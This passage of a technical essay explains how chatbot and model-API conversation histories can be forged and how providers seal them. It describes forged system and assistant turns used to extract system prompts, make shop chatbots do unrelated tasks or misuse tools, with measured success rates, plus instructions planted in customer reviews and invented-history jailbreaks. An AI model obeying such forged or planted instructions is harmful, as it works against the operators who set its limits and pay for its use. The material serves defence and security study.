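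The second macaroon can expire within seconds, so someone removed from the group soon loses access. Before sending the second macaroon, the visitor's software ties it to the first so that a dishonest recipient can't use it with a different one.

Since macaroons rely on MACs, only the issuing service can check them. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this, but each new restriction requires a new key pair, which took about 54 milliseconds to generate in their tests. Macaroons also lack a standard. In slides on the design, Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them and describes the most common library as "quirky, not widely liked".

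Macaroons are the closest of the web's designs to a conversation history that may only grow. If each message took the place of a restriction, the final tag would fix the content and order of all the messages, so a missing message would be as detectable as an altered one. But a client that received a new tag after every turn could save them all, return to an earlier turn and continue from there. It could also use the last tag to forge a new message under any role. Macaroons can safely let clients add restrictions because an extra restriction can only limit what the macaroon allows.

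## Forged turns in chatbots and model APIs

An ordinary message in a request to a model API carries no authentication tag, so its role is only the sender's claim about who wrote it. *Create a conversation*, in OpenAI's API reference, describes assistant messages as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". According to the same page, developers can start a conversation with up to 20 items of their own, which may include assistant messages, so the presumption can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the model.

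### Why the label matters

Models treat the same words differently depending on the message's role. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the application's operator. If the two conflict, the system message takes precedence. OpenAI ranks them the same way.

Providers train this ranking into their models using a method called the instruction hierarchy. The training includes examples in which a user message tries to override a system message and the model refuses. If the lamp shop's system prompt limits the chatbot to orders and returns, a customer who tells the chatbot to forget that rule should get a polite refusal.

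This works only if the customer can't choose the label. Before the model reads a conversation, the provider's software joins the messages into one text and labels each with its role. If a customer's sentence is labeled as a system message, a well-trained model obeys it for the same reason that it obeys the shop. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing one label is enough, and that the training did not prepare models for false labels.

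A forged assistant message gives the model a false record of its earlier replies, though it doesn't take priority over the shop's instructions. If a customer changes "30 days" to "90 days" in one of the chatbot's replies, the model may accept a late return because it has no other record of that reply.

### Histories kept in the visitor's browser

Many website owners install a ready-made chatbot plugin instead of writing their own program. Kaya and colleagues chose 17 plugins that use commercial models, seven for WordPress and ten that work on any website. In an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they found traces of these plugins on 10,417 websites. By April 2025 the number had reached 17,474. Most were small sites, but some belonged to local governments, universities and international airports. The researchers visited 200 of the sites and found a chatbot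 that answered on 125.

The researchers then installed each plugin on their own test site and watched what the browser sent. Three plugins kept one connection open for the whole chat, and the history stayed with that connection. The other 14 sent each message as a separate HTTP request, so they had to keep the history on a server, with the model provider, or in the visitor's browser. When the browser kept the history, it sent all or part of it back with each request.

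Eight plugins, used on about 8,000 of the websites, stored the conversation history in the browser and didn't check it when the browser sent it back. This let a visitor rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies or add new ones. In seven of the plugins, a visitor could also add system messages, which had the same authority as the owner's system prompt but didn't replace it.

This is the hidden-field error again, but it was harder for chatbot owners to notice tampering than for a shop owner in 2000, who could spot a suspicious price on an invoice. The plugins' dashboards showed the chatbot's usual greeting even if the visitor had deleted or replaced it, and showed no system messages, real or forged.

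One of the eight plugins, on more than 130 sites, contacted the model provider directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the owner's secret API key. Anyone who found the key could use the API at the owner's expense, and there was no server in between to check the conversation.

### How much difference a forged label made

Kaya and colleagues first measured the effect on live websites. They randomly picked 300 sites that used the most popular plugin and tried to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Asking alone worked on 1% of them. The rate rose to 56% with a forged system message and 55% with a forged assistant message. In all, 219 chatbots (73%) revealed their prompts. The researchers included their contact details in every request, offered site owners a way to opt out and left nothing behind except log entries.

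Most of these leaks did little harm in themselves, since 76% of the prompts were standard templates with minor, non-sensitive changes. But 97% instructed the chatbot to refuse questions outside its job, a limit that a forged message might override.

The researchers tested such limits in a simulated shop chatbot, using 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one test, they asked the chatbot to write a short computer program. The request is harmless, but the shop pays for every answer, so strangers could use a chatbot that will do any task at the shop's expense. The table shows the results for the five OpenAI models, the only ones in the test that accepted system messages in the middle of a conversation. Each figure comes from 50 attempts.

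| The shop's system prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Visitor's own message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets no strict limits | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Forbids tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Also forbids writing code | 24% | 0% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, the instruction hierarchy worked as intended. These models never wrote the program when the instruction was labeled as the visitor's, however loose the shop's prompt was. The other columns show how much that protection depended on the label being accurate.

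A specific prohibition also helped, but the owner has to think of it in advance, and it did not protect the chatbot's tools. In another test, the researchers tried to make the chatbot send an unauthorised notification through a company's messaging service. On the OpenAI models, forged system messages succeeded in 30% of attempts under the loosest system prompt and 60% under the strictest. Kaya and colleagues concluded that developers have to protect the instructions for each tool separately.

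Correct labels did not always prevent misuse either. Google's Gemini models misused the tool in every attempt even when the instruction came in the visitor's own message, so forging a label could not raise the rate.

By the study's estimate, forged histories made unwanted behaviour three to eight times as easy to elicit. The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and providers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages are out of date. The flaw in the plugins doesn't depend on the model, though. A newer model may be harder to mislead, but it still can't determine from a message's label who wrote it.

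### Labels that the website gets wrong

A message can also be mislabeled when no visitor has edited anything. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could collect text from the owner's website to help the chatbot answer questions about products, and seven of those passed the text to the model as system messages. If a product page includes customer reviews, the model then receives them with the same authority as the shop's own instructions.

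Kaya and colleagues checked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, and 13 of the chatbots could repeat details from customer reviews. The researchers planted instructions only in a simulation. There, putting website text under the tool role, which ranks lowest in the instruction hierarchy, was safest. Planted instructions were up to five times as successful when the text was placed elsewhere.

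Some of the larger, more advanced models did worst when the plugin added the text to the end of the system prompt. The researchers attributed this to these models' greater ability to follow instructions in the system prompt. If so, a wrong label may do more harm when the model is more capable.

Correct labels are a cheap improvement, although a genuine tool result under the right label can still contain harmful text.

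### What the plugin makers did

The researchers reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own servers, which fixed the flaw on about half of the affected websites. The company did not have to wait for thousands of site owners to install an update, because its servers already passed every message to the model.

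The maker of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the flaw but said that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message, but still accepts the message. The other six makers either did not reply or had not fixed the flaw when the study came out in November 2025.

The objection has some force, because a website may have good reasons to change a conversation before the model sees it. But the website can make those changes on its server after the browser sends the visitor's new message, so the browser doesn't need the power to make them. Moving the work to the server may mean rewriting some workflows.

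Delays in fixing the flaw became riskier as chatbots gained tools. The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, after its repair, and by April Kaya and colleagues had found 144 of its chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 42 had custom tools written by the site's own developers, for purposes such as tracking orders. The second plugin also supports custom tools, and it continued to accept edited histories. The researchers did not try to misuse any site's custom tools, so the practical danger is uncertain, but a forged turn that triggers an action could do more damage than one that only produces text.

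Each of the two most popular WordPress plugins in the study already had more than ten public reports of ordinary web flaws. Researchers had evidently been examining them, yet for nearly two years no one noticed that the plugins did not check the conversation history.

Kaya and colleagues recommend keeping the history on the server or with the model provider. Alternatively, the server can tag each legitimate message and check the tags when the client sends the messages back, although separate tags would not show that a message is missing.

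A website's server should also accept only user messages from the browser and add everything else itself. When the researchers ran their tests, Anthropic's and Google's models allowed only one system prompt, at the top of the request. Plugins usually got an error if a visitor's request contained another, which protected some sites by accident. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that on 28 May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 began to accept system messages later in the conversation, so a website can't rely on the provider to reject an extra one.

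### Invented histories at the provider's boundary

An API customer can invent a conversation history without exploiting a flaw in a website. In March 2025, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* reported that invented history weakened the safeguards of most of the models tested, which came from several companies.

Microsoft suggested that a provider could sign the conversation history with a secret key and check the signature on later requests, much as a website checks a tagged cookie. Alternatively, the provider could keep some of the conversation on its own servers. Microsoft said that Copilot and ChatGPT already did this and so were not susceptible. It also recommended filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which can catch some harmful exchanges even if the history is forged.

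Neither remedy protects open models much, since people can download and run them themselves. Microsoft noted that such a model would need a new input format with room for signatures. Even then, the person running the model would usually control the software that checked the signatures.

Copilot and ChatGPT are finished products in which people type only their own messages, but an API customer may also be allowed to write the assistant's. A provider that stores the conversation prevents invented turns only if it also rejects turns supplied by the customer. OpenAI's stored conversations, for example, can begin with assistant messages that the developer wrote. Similarly, a provider can easily sign the replies it produces, but it must still decide how to handle a history that contains unsigned replies.

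Forged turns sent through a careless website can also lead the provider to penalize the website's account for a user's misuse. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let platforms and resellers state which of their customers each request is for. After misuse, Anthropic can restrict that customer rather than the whole company, though the profile doesn't show who wrote any particular message.

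### Why developers rewrite conversations

Developers edit histories for several honest reasons:

| Reason for the edit | What the developer sends | How it differs from the real conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Giving examples | Sample questions with hand-written answers | The exchange never happened |
| Redaction | An earlier message without a customer's card number | The wording has changed |
| Compaction | A summary, followed by the latest messages | Most of the messages are missing |
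| Switching models | Replies from a different model | The model reading them did not write them |
| Safety testing | An invented reply in which the model behaves badly | The model never gave it |

Some of these edits protect the end user. If a customer types a card number into the lamp shop's chatbot, the shop should remove it before sending the conversation again. If the provider required the original wording, the shop would have to keep sending the number or abandon the conversation.

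Compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary, is often unavoidable because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic itself helps customers send histories that differ from what happened, by offering several versions of compaction and a feature that clears old tool results when a conversation approaches the limit. In November 2025 it added automatic summaries to two of its programming libraries, so that the customer's own software shortened the history. It added a server-side version in February 2026. Since September 2026 developers have been able to request a signed summary from the API and send it in place of the messages it covers.

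Switching models is just as routine. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes conversations that move between models when a router picks a different one or another model takes over after a refusal. Another company's model may also take a turn. The developer should keep sending the whole conversation. In practice, the assistant label on a message means that some model, or a developer standing in for one, wrote it.

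Safety testers invent turns for the same reason that attackers do, to see whether a model will go along with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit in which one model tests another. The auditing model can write the system prompt and the user's messages, make up tool results, insert replies attributed to the tested model, and rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic ran about 2,400 of these investigations on each model it compared. One score measures how often a model behaves badly after the auditor has inserted harmful turns attributed to it. Outside researchers who test models through the public API would lose this method if providers accepted only genuine histories.

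A safety tester and an attacker may send the same invented reply for different purposes, and a signature on the conversation history would not reveal the sender's purpose.

### Prefill and its removal

For years Anthropic also let developers write the beginning of the model's reply, a practice called prefill. The developer ended the list of messages with an unfinished assistant message, and the model continued from the last word. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it as a "powerful technique". A developer who wanted structured data could supply the opening bracket, and the model would continue in that format without an introduction. Prefill could also help a model stay in character during role-play.

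Prefill gave developers unusually close control because a language model produces text by continuing what is already there. The model can still depart from an invented earlier reply in its next message, but with prefill it starts partway through a sentence presented as its own.

Anthropic ended support for prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Requests that use it on that model or later ones, such as Claude Fable 5, now return an error. Models older than the 4.6 generation kept the feature. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that models had become good enough at following instructions that most uses no longer needed prefill. The guide suggests a substitute for each common use. Developers can request a fixed output format through a separate feature, or tell the model to skip the introduction. To resume an interrupted reply, they can send a user message that quotes its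 last words and asks the model to continue.

Another former use on the list was to "steer around unnecessary refusals". Anthropic says that its models now refuse more appropriately, so a clear request should be enough. It does not give safety as the reason for removing prefill, but the system card shows a safety benefit. The card describes prefill as more powerful than inserting complete replies. Anthropic kept prefill available to its own auditing model because prefill can help draw out information about the model being tested. However, it told the scoring model that bad behaviour after a prefill did not represent an opportunity for real-world misuse, since customers could no longer use prefill.

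Developers can still insert complete assistant messages, but the system card reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable to harmful ones than Opus 4.5. This improvement came from training and does not restrict what developers can edit. Anthropic has set stricter limits on conversations that contain thinking blocks. Its newest models reject a thinking block if anything before it has changed.

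## How model providers seal reasoning and history

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, check the result and sometimes start again. Providers don't show customers the full text of this reasoning, but the model may need it later, especially when it uses tools. At the lamp shop, the model might work out that a refund depends on the delivery date, request an order lookup and stop. The shop's program runs the lookup and sends the result in a new request so the model can continue the same reply. A stateless endpoint keeps none of the earlier reasoning, so the client has to send it back.

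OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore give the client an encrypted copy of the reasoning to store and return. This copy works much like an encrypted session cookie, except that it belongs to a conversation the developer may want to edit. The three providers differ mainly in how much of that conversation must stay unchanged.

| Provider | What the client stores | What the API checks | What happens if the check fails |
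|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning items | Whether anyone has altered the encrypted reasoning | An error |
| Google | Thought signatures | Whether the tool calls in the current turn have their signatures | An error |
| Anthropic | Thinking blocks | Whether Claude produced the block and, on the newest models, whether anything before it has changed | An error, or the model answers without the block |

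### OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items

OpenAI's Responses API returns each reply as a list of items, such as messages, tool calls and reasoning. A reasoning item contains the encrypted reasoning and a readable summary if the developer requests one. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, written when GPT-5.5 was the company's main model, developers had to request the encrypted reasoning. They needed it if they had turned off storage or their organisation had arranged for OpenAI to retain no data. OpenAI now returns it by default.

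The guide told developers that if they shortened a conversation, they should leave untouched everything between the user's last message and the latest tool result. They could also send back older reasoning items, because OpenAI's systems would ignore any that weren't relevant.

At that time the API normally discarded the reasoning at the end of each turn. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.6 added persisted reasoning in July, which lets a model use its reasoning from earlier turns. This makes it more awkward to edit earlier messages, because reasoning from the third turn may still be in use at the twentieth, and the developer may have rewritten the messages it refers to by then. OpenAI now tells developers who send reasoning items back to "preserve the history that produced them".

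On 17 November 2026, GPT-6.2 changed how the API preserves reasoning when a developer edits the beginning of a conversation. The changelog entry refers developers to a migration guide but doesn't specify whether such an edit causes an error or only the loss of the reasoning.

### Google's thought signatures

Google's Gemini models attach a thought signature, an encrypted representation of their reasoning, to parts of a reply. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* compares it to a "save state" from which the model resumes after a tool call.

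Google's *Thought signatures*, in the version for developers who use the Gemini API directly, requires a developer's program to send back the signatures on tool calls from the current turn. A turn starts with a user's message, ends with the model's final answer, and can contain several steps, each with one or more tool calls, which Google calls function calls. In Google's example, a user asks the model to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is delayed. The model calls the flight tool, and the call carries signature A. The program returns the flight status along with signature A, and the model then calls the taxi tool with signature B. The next request has to include both signatures. Once the user asks something else, a new turn begins and the API no longer checks for either.

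Gemini 3 models reject a request if the first function call in any step of the current turn lacks its signature. When the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Gemini may also attach a signature to the end of an ordinary text reply. Leaving that one out causes no error, but it may lower the quality of later answers. Gemini 3 Pro Image accepts requests with missing signatures, even on function calls.

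Developers also have to return a signature in the same part of the reply it came in, and Google Cloud warns them not to merge a signed part with an unsigned one.

These validation rules cover the model's place in a task, not the wording of the conversation. Google says it made the checks stricter in Gemini 3 to improve function calling. Developers can still shorten or correct earlier turns, and they have many honest reasons to do so.

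Some function calls never had a signature because Gemini didn't make them. A conversation may have started with another company's model, or the developer's own program may have run a fixed lookup and recorded it as a call. For these cases, Google documents a set value that the sender can put in the signature field to make the API skip the check. Google strongly discourages skipping the check where developers can avoid it, and Google Cloud calls it a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

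The exemption resembles the unsigned tokens that some JWT libraries once accepted, since in both cases the sender's own data switches off the check. But a forged login token let a stranger into somebody else's account, while a developer who uses Google's exemption is a paying customer supplying function calls they are allowed to supply. The exemption does let a request pass validation even if Gemini never made the calls in it. If Google wanted the signatures to prove that Gemini made the calls, it could make the exemption a setting on the developer's account, which the contents of a message couldn't change.

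### Anthropic's thinking blocks

An Anthropic thinking block has a readable part and an encrypted part. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the readable part is a summary written by a different model, and that on newer models it is empty unless the developer asks for it. The encrypted part, which Anthropic calls the signature, holds the full reasoning. It isn't a digital signature that outsiders could check with a public key.

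When the client sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature field to recover the reasoning and verify that Claude produced it. If the readable part was empty, the server ignores anything the client has written there, just as an online shop should ignore a price sent by the browser.

While the model is using tools, the developer must return its thinking blocks complete and in their original order. Outside tool use, developers may leave out thinking from earlier turns, but they may not remove a block between two they keep. For safety reasons, the API sometimes returns a block with no readable part, under a different type name. Client software that looks only for the ordinary type will silently lose these blocks.

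Newer Claude models use the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older ones use only the reasoning from the current turn. As with OpenAI's persisted reasoning, this raises the question of what should happen when the reasoning is kept but the conversation around it changes.

### The prefix check

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs rejected altered reasoning blocks but accepted unaltered ones in other sessions and even under other accounts. The APIs checked the blocks' integrity but did not bind them to a session or account. Green urged both companies to prevent this reuse.

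With its newest models, Anthropic ties each thinking block to the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. When a developer sends a block back, the API checks that this context matches what the model had when it produced the block. This is called the prefix check, after the part of the conversation that precedes the block. Developers may add to the end of a conversation, but if they change anything earlier, every thinking block after the change fails the check. An edit near the beginning can therefore invalidate nearly all of the model's reasoning.

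By default, the API returns an error when a request fails the check. The developer can instead have the API drop the failing blocks. The request then succeeds, the response lists what was dropped, and the model answers without that reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can greatly increase the amount of text the model generates, which the customer pays for.

Anthropic also restricts which models can read a block. Claude Fable 5.1 can use reasoning from the less advanced Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't use reasoning from Fable 5.1. This fits Anthropic's policy of restricting the transfer of reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

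Thinking blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. It says it restricts blocks to these accounts partly because a block may contain private information that isn't visible in the transcript, which could otherwise be exposed if the transcript leaked. The other reason it gives is that people who collect reasoning against its rules could otherwise move their transcripts to a new account after a ban.

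If a request sends back a block under the wrong model or account, the API drops the block from that request and doesn't charge for it. This never causes an error, because developers often don't control switches between models or accounts, and an error would interrupt ordinary work. The API leaves the developer's stored messages unchanged, so the original model can read its old blocks again if the conversation returns to it with its history intact.

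The prefix check applies to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, which also meant existing customers didn't have to change their software immediately.

### How such a binding could work

Anthropic has not published the algorithm behind the check. The following scheme is only an illustration of how a server could do the same job with the tools that websites use for cookies. It first hashes everything before the block:

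*p* = H(system prompt, tools, *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ)

Here H is a hash function and *m*₁ to *m*ₖ are the messages so far. The server then computes a tag:

*t* = MAC(*K*, *p* ∥ model ∥ account ∥ *r*)

*K* is the server's secret key and *r* is the encrypted reasoning. The block carries *r*, the names of the model and account, and the tag *t*. The server has to encode the fields unambiguously, which WordPress failed to do in 2008.

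When the block comes back, the server recomputes *p* from the conversation it received, then recomputes *t* and compares it with the tag in the block. The server needs to store only the key. Because a hash has a fixed length, the tag's input doesn't grow with the history. As in a macaroon, one tag authenticates the content and order of everything before it, but here the client can't use the tag to add anything.

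Requiring the model and the account to match exactly would be too strict, because some models are allowed to read each other's blocks and some accounts are linked. After checking the tag, the server would instead look up both names in a list of permitted combinations.

Suppose the customer in the lamp shop has asked to start a return. The model produces a reasoning block, then a call to look up the order. The table shows how the illustrated scheme would respond to different requests, alongside the behaviour Anthropic documents.

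| What the client sends next | Effect in the illustration | What Anthropic's API does |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation with the lookup result added | Nothing the tag covers has changed | Uses the block |
| "30 days" changed to "90 days" in an earlier reply | *p* changes, so the tag doesn't match | Returns an error or drops the block |
| A new tool added to the tool definitions | *p* changes, so the tag doesn't match | Returns an error or drops the block |
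| The same conversation sent to a model that can't read the block | The tag matches, but the list doesn't permit the model | Drops the block without an error |
| The same conversation from an unlinked account | The tag matches, but the list doesn't permit the account | Drops the block without an error, for the four models whose blocks are tied to accounts |

### A defence against distillation

Anthropic introduced the check to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic's terms prohibit customers from doing this without permission. Reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it contains the steps that led to an answer as well as the answer. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that used thousands of fake accounts, and warns that models trained this way can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks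 and weapons development.

Encryption was supposed to keep the reasoning secret, but the server decrypts each block for the model to read. Anthropic found that a user could get the model to print the reasoning inside a block by changing the messages that precede it. Like the padding attacks on encrypted cookies, this didn't require breaking the encryption. In both cases, data stored on the client stays secret only if the server also controls the conditions under which it decrypts that data.

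The check is one of several defences. Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for signs of distillation, and its newer models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. In its announcement, Anthropic promises only to make distillation more difficult and gives no figures for how much the check has reduced it.

### What the check does not cover

The prefix check lets most forged turns through, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a defence against them. If a conversation contains no thinking blocks, the check has nothing to compare. Developers can still write assistant messages by hand. They can also add a reply from another provider's model as ordinary text without invalidating Claude's earlier thinking.

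The check also doesn't show who wrote the earlier messages. A developer may begin a conversation with two invented exchanges as examples. When Claude then produces a thinking block, the API ties the block to those examples just as it would to real replies. A later match shows only that the examples haven't changed since the block was produced.

The check doesn't show that the history is current either. Each block covers only what came before it, so if someone goes back to an earlier point in a chat and continues from there, the remaining blocks still match. This lets chat applications keep their "edit and resend" buttons, but the API can't distinguish a user who has changed their mind from one who has sent back an old copy to hide a later refund.

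Even when the check finds a change, the altered conversation may still reach the model. If the developer has chosen to drop blocks that fail, the reasoning in them is lost, but the model still receives the edited messages. The check therefore protects the encrypted reasoning much more strictly than the history.

If a shop keeps its chatbot's history in the customer's browser and that history includes thinking blocks, a request may fail when the customer has changed an earlier reply. The shop can't rely on this accidental protection, because outside tool use the API doesn't require earlier thinking blocks, so leaving them out doesn't cause an error.

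### Compaction and signed summaries

The binding also makes it harder for honest developers to edit conversations, and compaction is affected most. Suppose a coding assistant has exchanged 200 messages with its user, and its software replaces the first 180 with a one-page summary. The last 20 messages are unchanged, but every thinking block in them fails the check because it was produced after the original 180 messages rather than the summary.

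Anthropic considers this the most likely reason developers will have to change their software. As a replacement, it offers signed summaries that the API writes. The signature lets the server recognise its own summary and accept it in place of the original messages, which it can't do with a summary the client wrote. The service can keep the most recent turns word for word and prepare the summary in the background while the model continues working.

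Developers who wrote their own compaction have to either give it up or lose reasoning each time they use it. The signature also shows only where the summary came from, so a summary that leaves out a customer's complaint still has a valid signature.

### Removing a secret from the history

If the lamp shop removes a customer's card number from an earlier message, the blocks after that message fail on models with the prefix check.

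The shop also has reason to discard those blocks because the model may have repeated the card number in its reasoning, which the shop can't search because it is encrypted. Anthropic therefore tells developers who remove secrets, personal data or injected instructions to delete every thinking block after the text first appears.

The number of thinking blocks the shop must delete depends on when the secret first appeared. In a conversation of 20 exchanges with one thinking block in each reply, the shop must delete 18 blocks if a card number first appears in the customer's third message, but only one if it first appears in the last. Removing secrets before the model sees them avoids the problem, but the shop's software won't catch all of them.

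Deleting the reasoning would be good practice even without the check. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page may have influenced the model's plans, and removing only the page would leave those plans in place. Developers might easily forget to delete the reasoning, and the check raises an error when they do.

### Changes that have to go at the end

Developers often changed the beginning of a conversation for convenience. Some updated the system prompt with the current time, repeated an important reminder at every turn, or removed a tool that the model no longer needed. If the history can only grow, developers have to make such changes by adding to it.

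Anthropic lets developers add or remove tools partway through a conversation without changing earlier turns, although this feature was still in beta. OpenAI lets developers change how much a model reasons by adding an item to the conversation. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to models from many companies, advises developers who move to Fable 5.1 to put reminders in temporary system messages instead of inserting them into every turn.

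A reminder that used to be in the system prompt may now be a system message between two customer messages, so a website has even more reason to accept only user messages from the browser.

Some Claude models don't accept system messages partway through a conversation. When a conversation switches to one of these models, Anthropic tells developers to omit those messages from requests to it but keep them in their own records. If developers don't restore the messages when the conversation returns to the first model, the history has changed and the prefix check can fail.

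Keeping the beginning of a prompt unchanged also saves money, because providers can store the processed beginning and charge less when the next request reuses it. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* explains that this prompt caching works only if the beginning is identical byte for byte, so a timestamp in the system prompt, a reordered tool or an edited message can silently prevent it. LiteLLM, which makes gateway software, lists the price of reading cached text as a tenth of the normal input price, and the price of storing it for five minutes as 1.25 times the normal price. At those rates, rereading a cached conversation of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) costs as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens. Storing the whole conversation again after an early change costs as much as 125,000.

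So developers who wanted to limit costs already had a reason not to change the beginning of a conversation. Changing it by mistake used to only raise the bill, but under the prefix check it can stop the application.

### Gateways and clients that alter messages

Other software besides the developer's program often handles a conversation. A coding assistant may save it to disk and reload it the next day, and a gateway may convert it from one company's format to another's. This matters little if the provider reads only the text, but a client that trims trailing spaces or tidies a tool call may no longer send back exactly what the API returned.

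System messages show how a conversion can go wrong. According to LiteLLM's report on a caching incident, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, began sending system messages in the middle of conversations on 28 May 2026, the day the first Claude model accepted them. Claude Code's changelog didn't mention this. Amazon's Bedrock service has two interfaces for Anthropic's models, and one of them requires all system instructions to be in a single field at the top. To use that interface, a gateway has to move each later system message into that field, which alters the beginning of the conversation every time a new one arrives. In a model with the prefix check, this change would invalidate the thinking that follows it as well as the cache.

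An error can also persist if a client saves an altered message in its history, because every later request then includes that message and fails in the same way. The failures continue until someone restores the original text, removes the affected thinking blocks or returns to a point in the conversation before the change.

Some clients don't reliably return the encrypted reasoning. In *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed*, a discussion on the Cursor code editor's forum, one reply warned that this was "currently unreliable" for people who connected their own API keys. The editor might not use the encrypted data even if the provider had returned it correctly, and there was no date for a fix. Users would still see the reasoning on screen, so they might not notice that the model was no longer receiving it.

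To catch such changes early, OpenRouter suggests that developers set Anthropic's API to drop failing blocks and log the list of dropped blocks in each response. The application keeps running, and the log shows when a block has failed because some part of the software changed the history.

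## Conversations stored by the model provider

A model provider can keep the conversation on its own servers and give the developer an identifier for it, as a website does with a session. The provider then doesn't have to check a history that the client sends back. OpenAI offers this kind of storage in two forms. Anthropic added its own version in beta on 2 November 2026.

### What the client sends and what the provider keeps

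In OpenAI's response chaining, each request contains the new message and the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, and developers can view them in a log or retrieve them through the API. Top-level instructions apply only to the request that contains them, so the lamp shop would have to resend its returns policy with every request. If the shop instead puts the policy in a developer message at the start, the message stays in the chain.

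OpenAI's Conversations API stores messages, tool calls and tool results in a lasting object with a single identifier. The developer can reuse that identifier on another device or in a later job. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to these conversations, and OpenAI keeps them until someone deletes them.

Anthropic calls its version message threads. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the client asks the server to hold the conversation when it sends the first request. Each later request identifies the previous response and contains only the new messages. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the server holds the thread encrypted in memory and never writes it to durable storage.

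| Method | What the client sends at each turn | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI response chaining | The new message, the previous response's identifier and any top-level instructions | Each response in the chain | 30 days by default |
| OpenAI Conversations API | The new message and the conversation's identifier | Messages, tool calls and tool results | Until someone deletes them |
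| Anthropic message threads | The new messages and the previous response's identifier | The conversation, system prompt and tool definitions | The thread expires 5 minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use |

Over 20 requests, a client using one of these methods sends 20 messages instead of 400.

Both companies promote storage for its speed and cost. Anthropic lists smaller requests and replies that start sooner. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends the newer interface, which supports both of OpenAI's methods, over the older one, where the developer has to manage the history. In OpenAI's internal tests, the newer interface made 40% to 80% better use of cached text and scored 3% better on a programming benchmark. The tests compared whole interfaces, so they don't show how much of the gain came from storage. Neither company lists protection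 against tampering among the benefits.

Anthropic's threads expire too soon to replace the developer's own records. If a customer leaves the chat for six minutes to look for a receipt, the thread expires, and the shop has to resend the history from its own copy. If that copy is in the customer's browser, the shop is again trusting a history that the customer can edit.

### Unchanged since stored, or actually said

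Once the provider stores the conversation, the customer's browser no longer supplies the chatbot's earlier replies, so the customer can't change "30 days" to "90 days" in one of them. But storage protects a message only after the provider receives it, so a reply that hasn't changed since then may still be one the model never generated.

OpenAI lets a developer start a new conversation with assistant messages the developer wrote and with records of tool use, so a stored conversation can begin with the results of a file search that never ran. Anthropic's threads can presumably begin with invented replies too, since a request that creates a thread has the same list of messages as any other request.

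The risk is greater when the developer didn't write the items either. Suppose the lamp shop used to keep chat histories in its customers' browsers and now copies them into stored conversations. Any reply a customer forged before the move becomes part of the provider's record, where it looks the same as a genuine one.

The provider could solve this by recording where each item came from. It knows which replies its model produced, so it could mark them when it stores them and mark everything else as supplied by the developer. Developers could still write their own examples, and anyone investigating a disputed promise could see whether the model had made it.

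### Who may use a conversation identifier

Someone who steals a conversation identifier also needs the developer's secret API key to access the conversation through the provider, whereas a stolen session identifier is enough by itself. But the shop's server has that key and uses it for every customer.

If the customer's browser sends the identifier with each message and the shop's server forwards it without checking whose conversation it is, one customer could continue another's conversation. This is broken object-level authorisation, where the object is a conversation instead of an order. The model might then repeat the other person's order details. The intruder's messages would also stay in the history and could affect the next answer the real customer received. The provider would have no reason to refuse the request, because the key would be valid and the conversation would belong to the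 shop's account.

The shop can prevent this by recording which customer owns each conversation and looking up the conversation's identifier from the customer's login session, so the browser never needs to send it. The shop should also create each conversation itself rather than accept one that the browser names, for the same reason that a site issues a new session identifier at login to prevent session fixation.

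OpenAI's ChatKit, a ready-made chat interface for websites, uses a session object for the connection between the browser and the provider. As documented by OpenAI, each session has a user, a client secret and an expiry time, and the developer can cancel it. The browser therefore gets a temporary credential for one user instead of the shop's API key. The shop still has to specify the right user when it creates the session.

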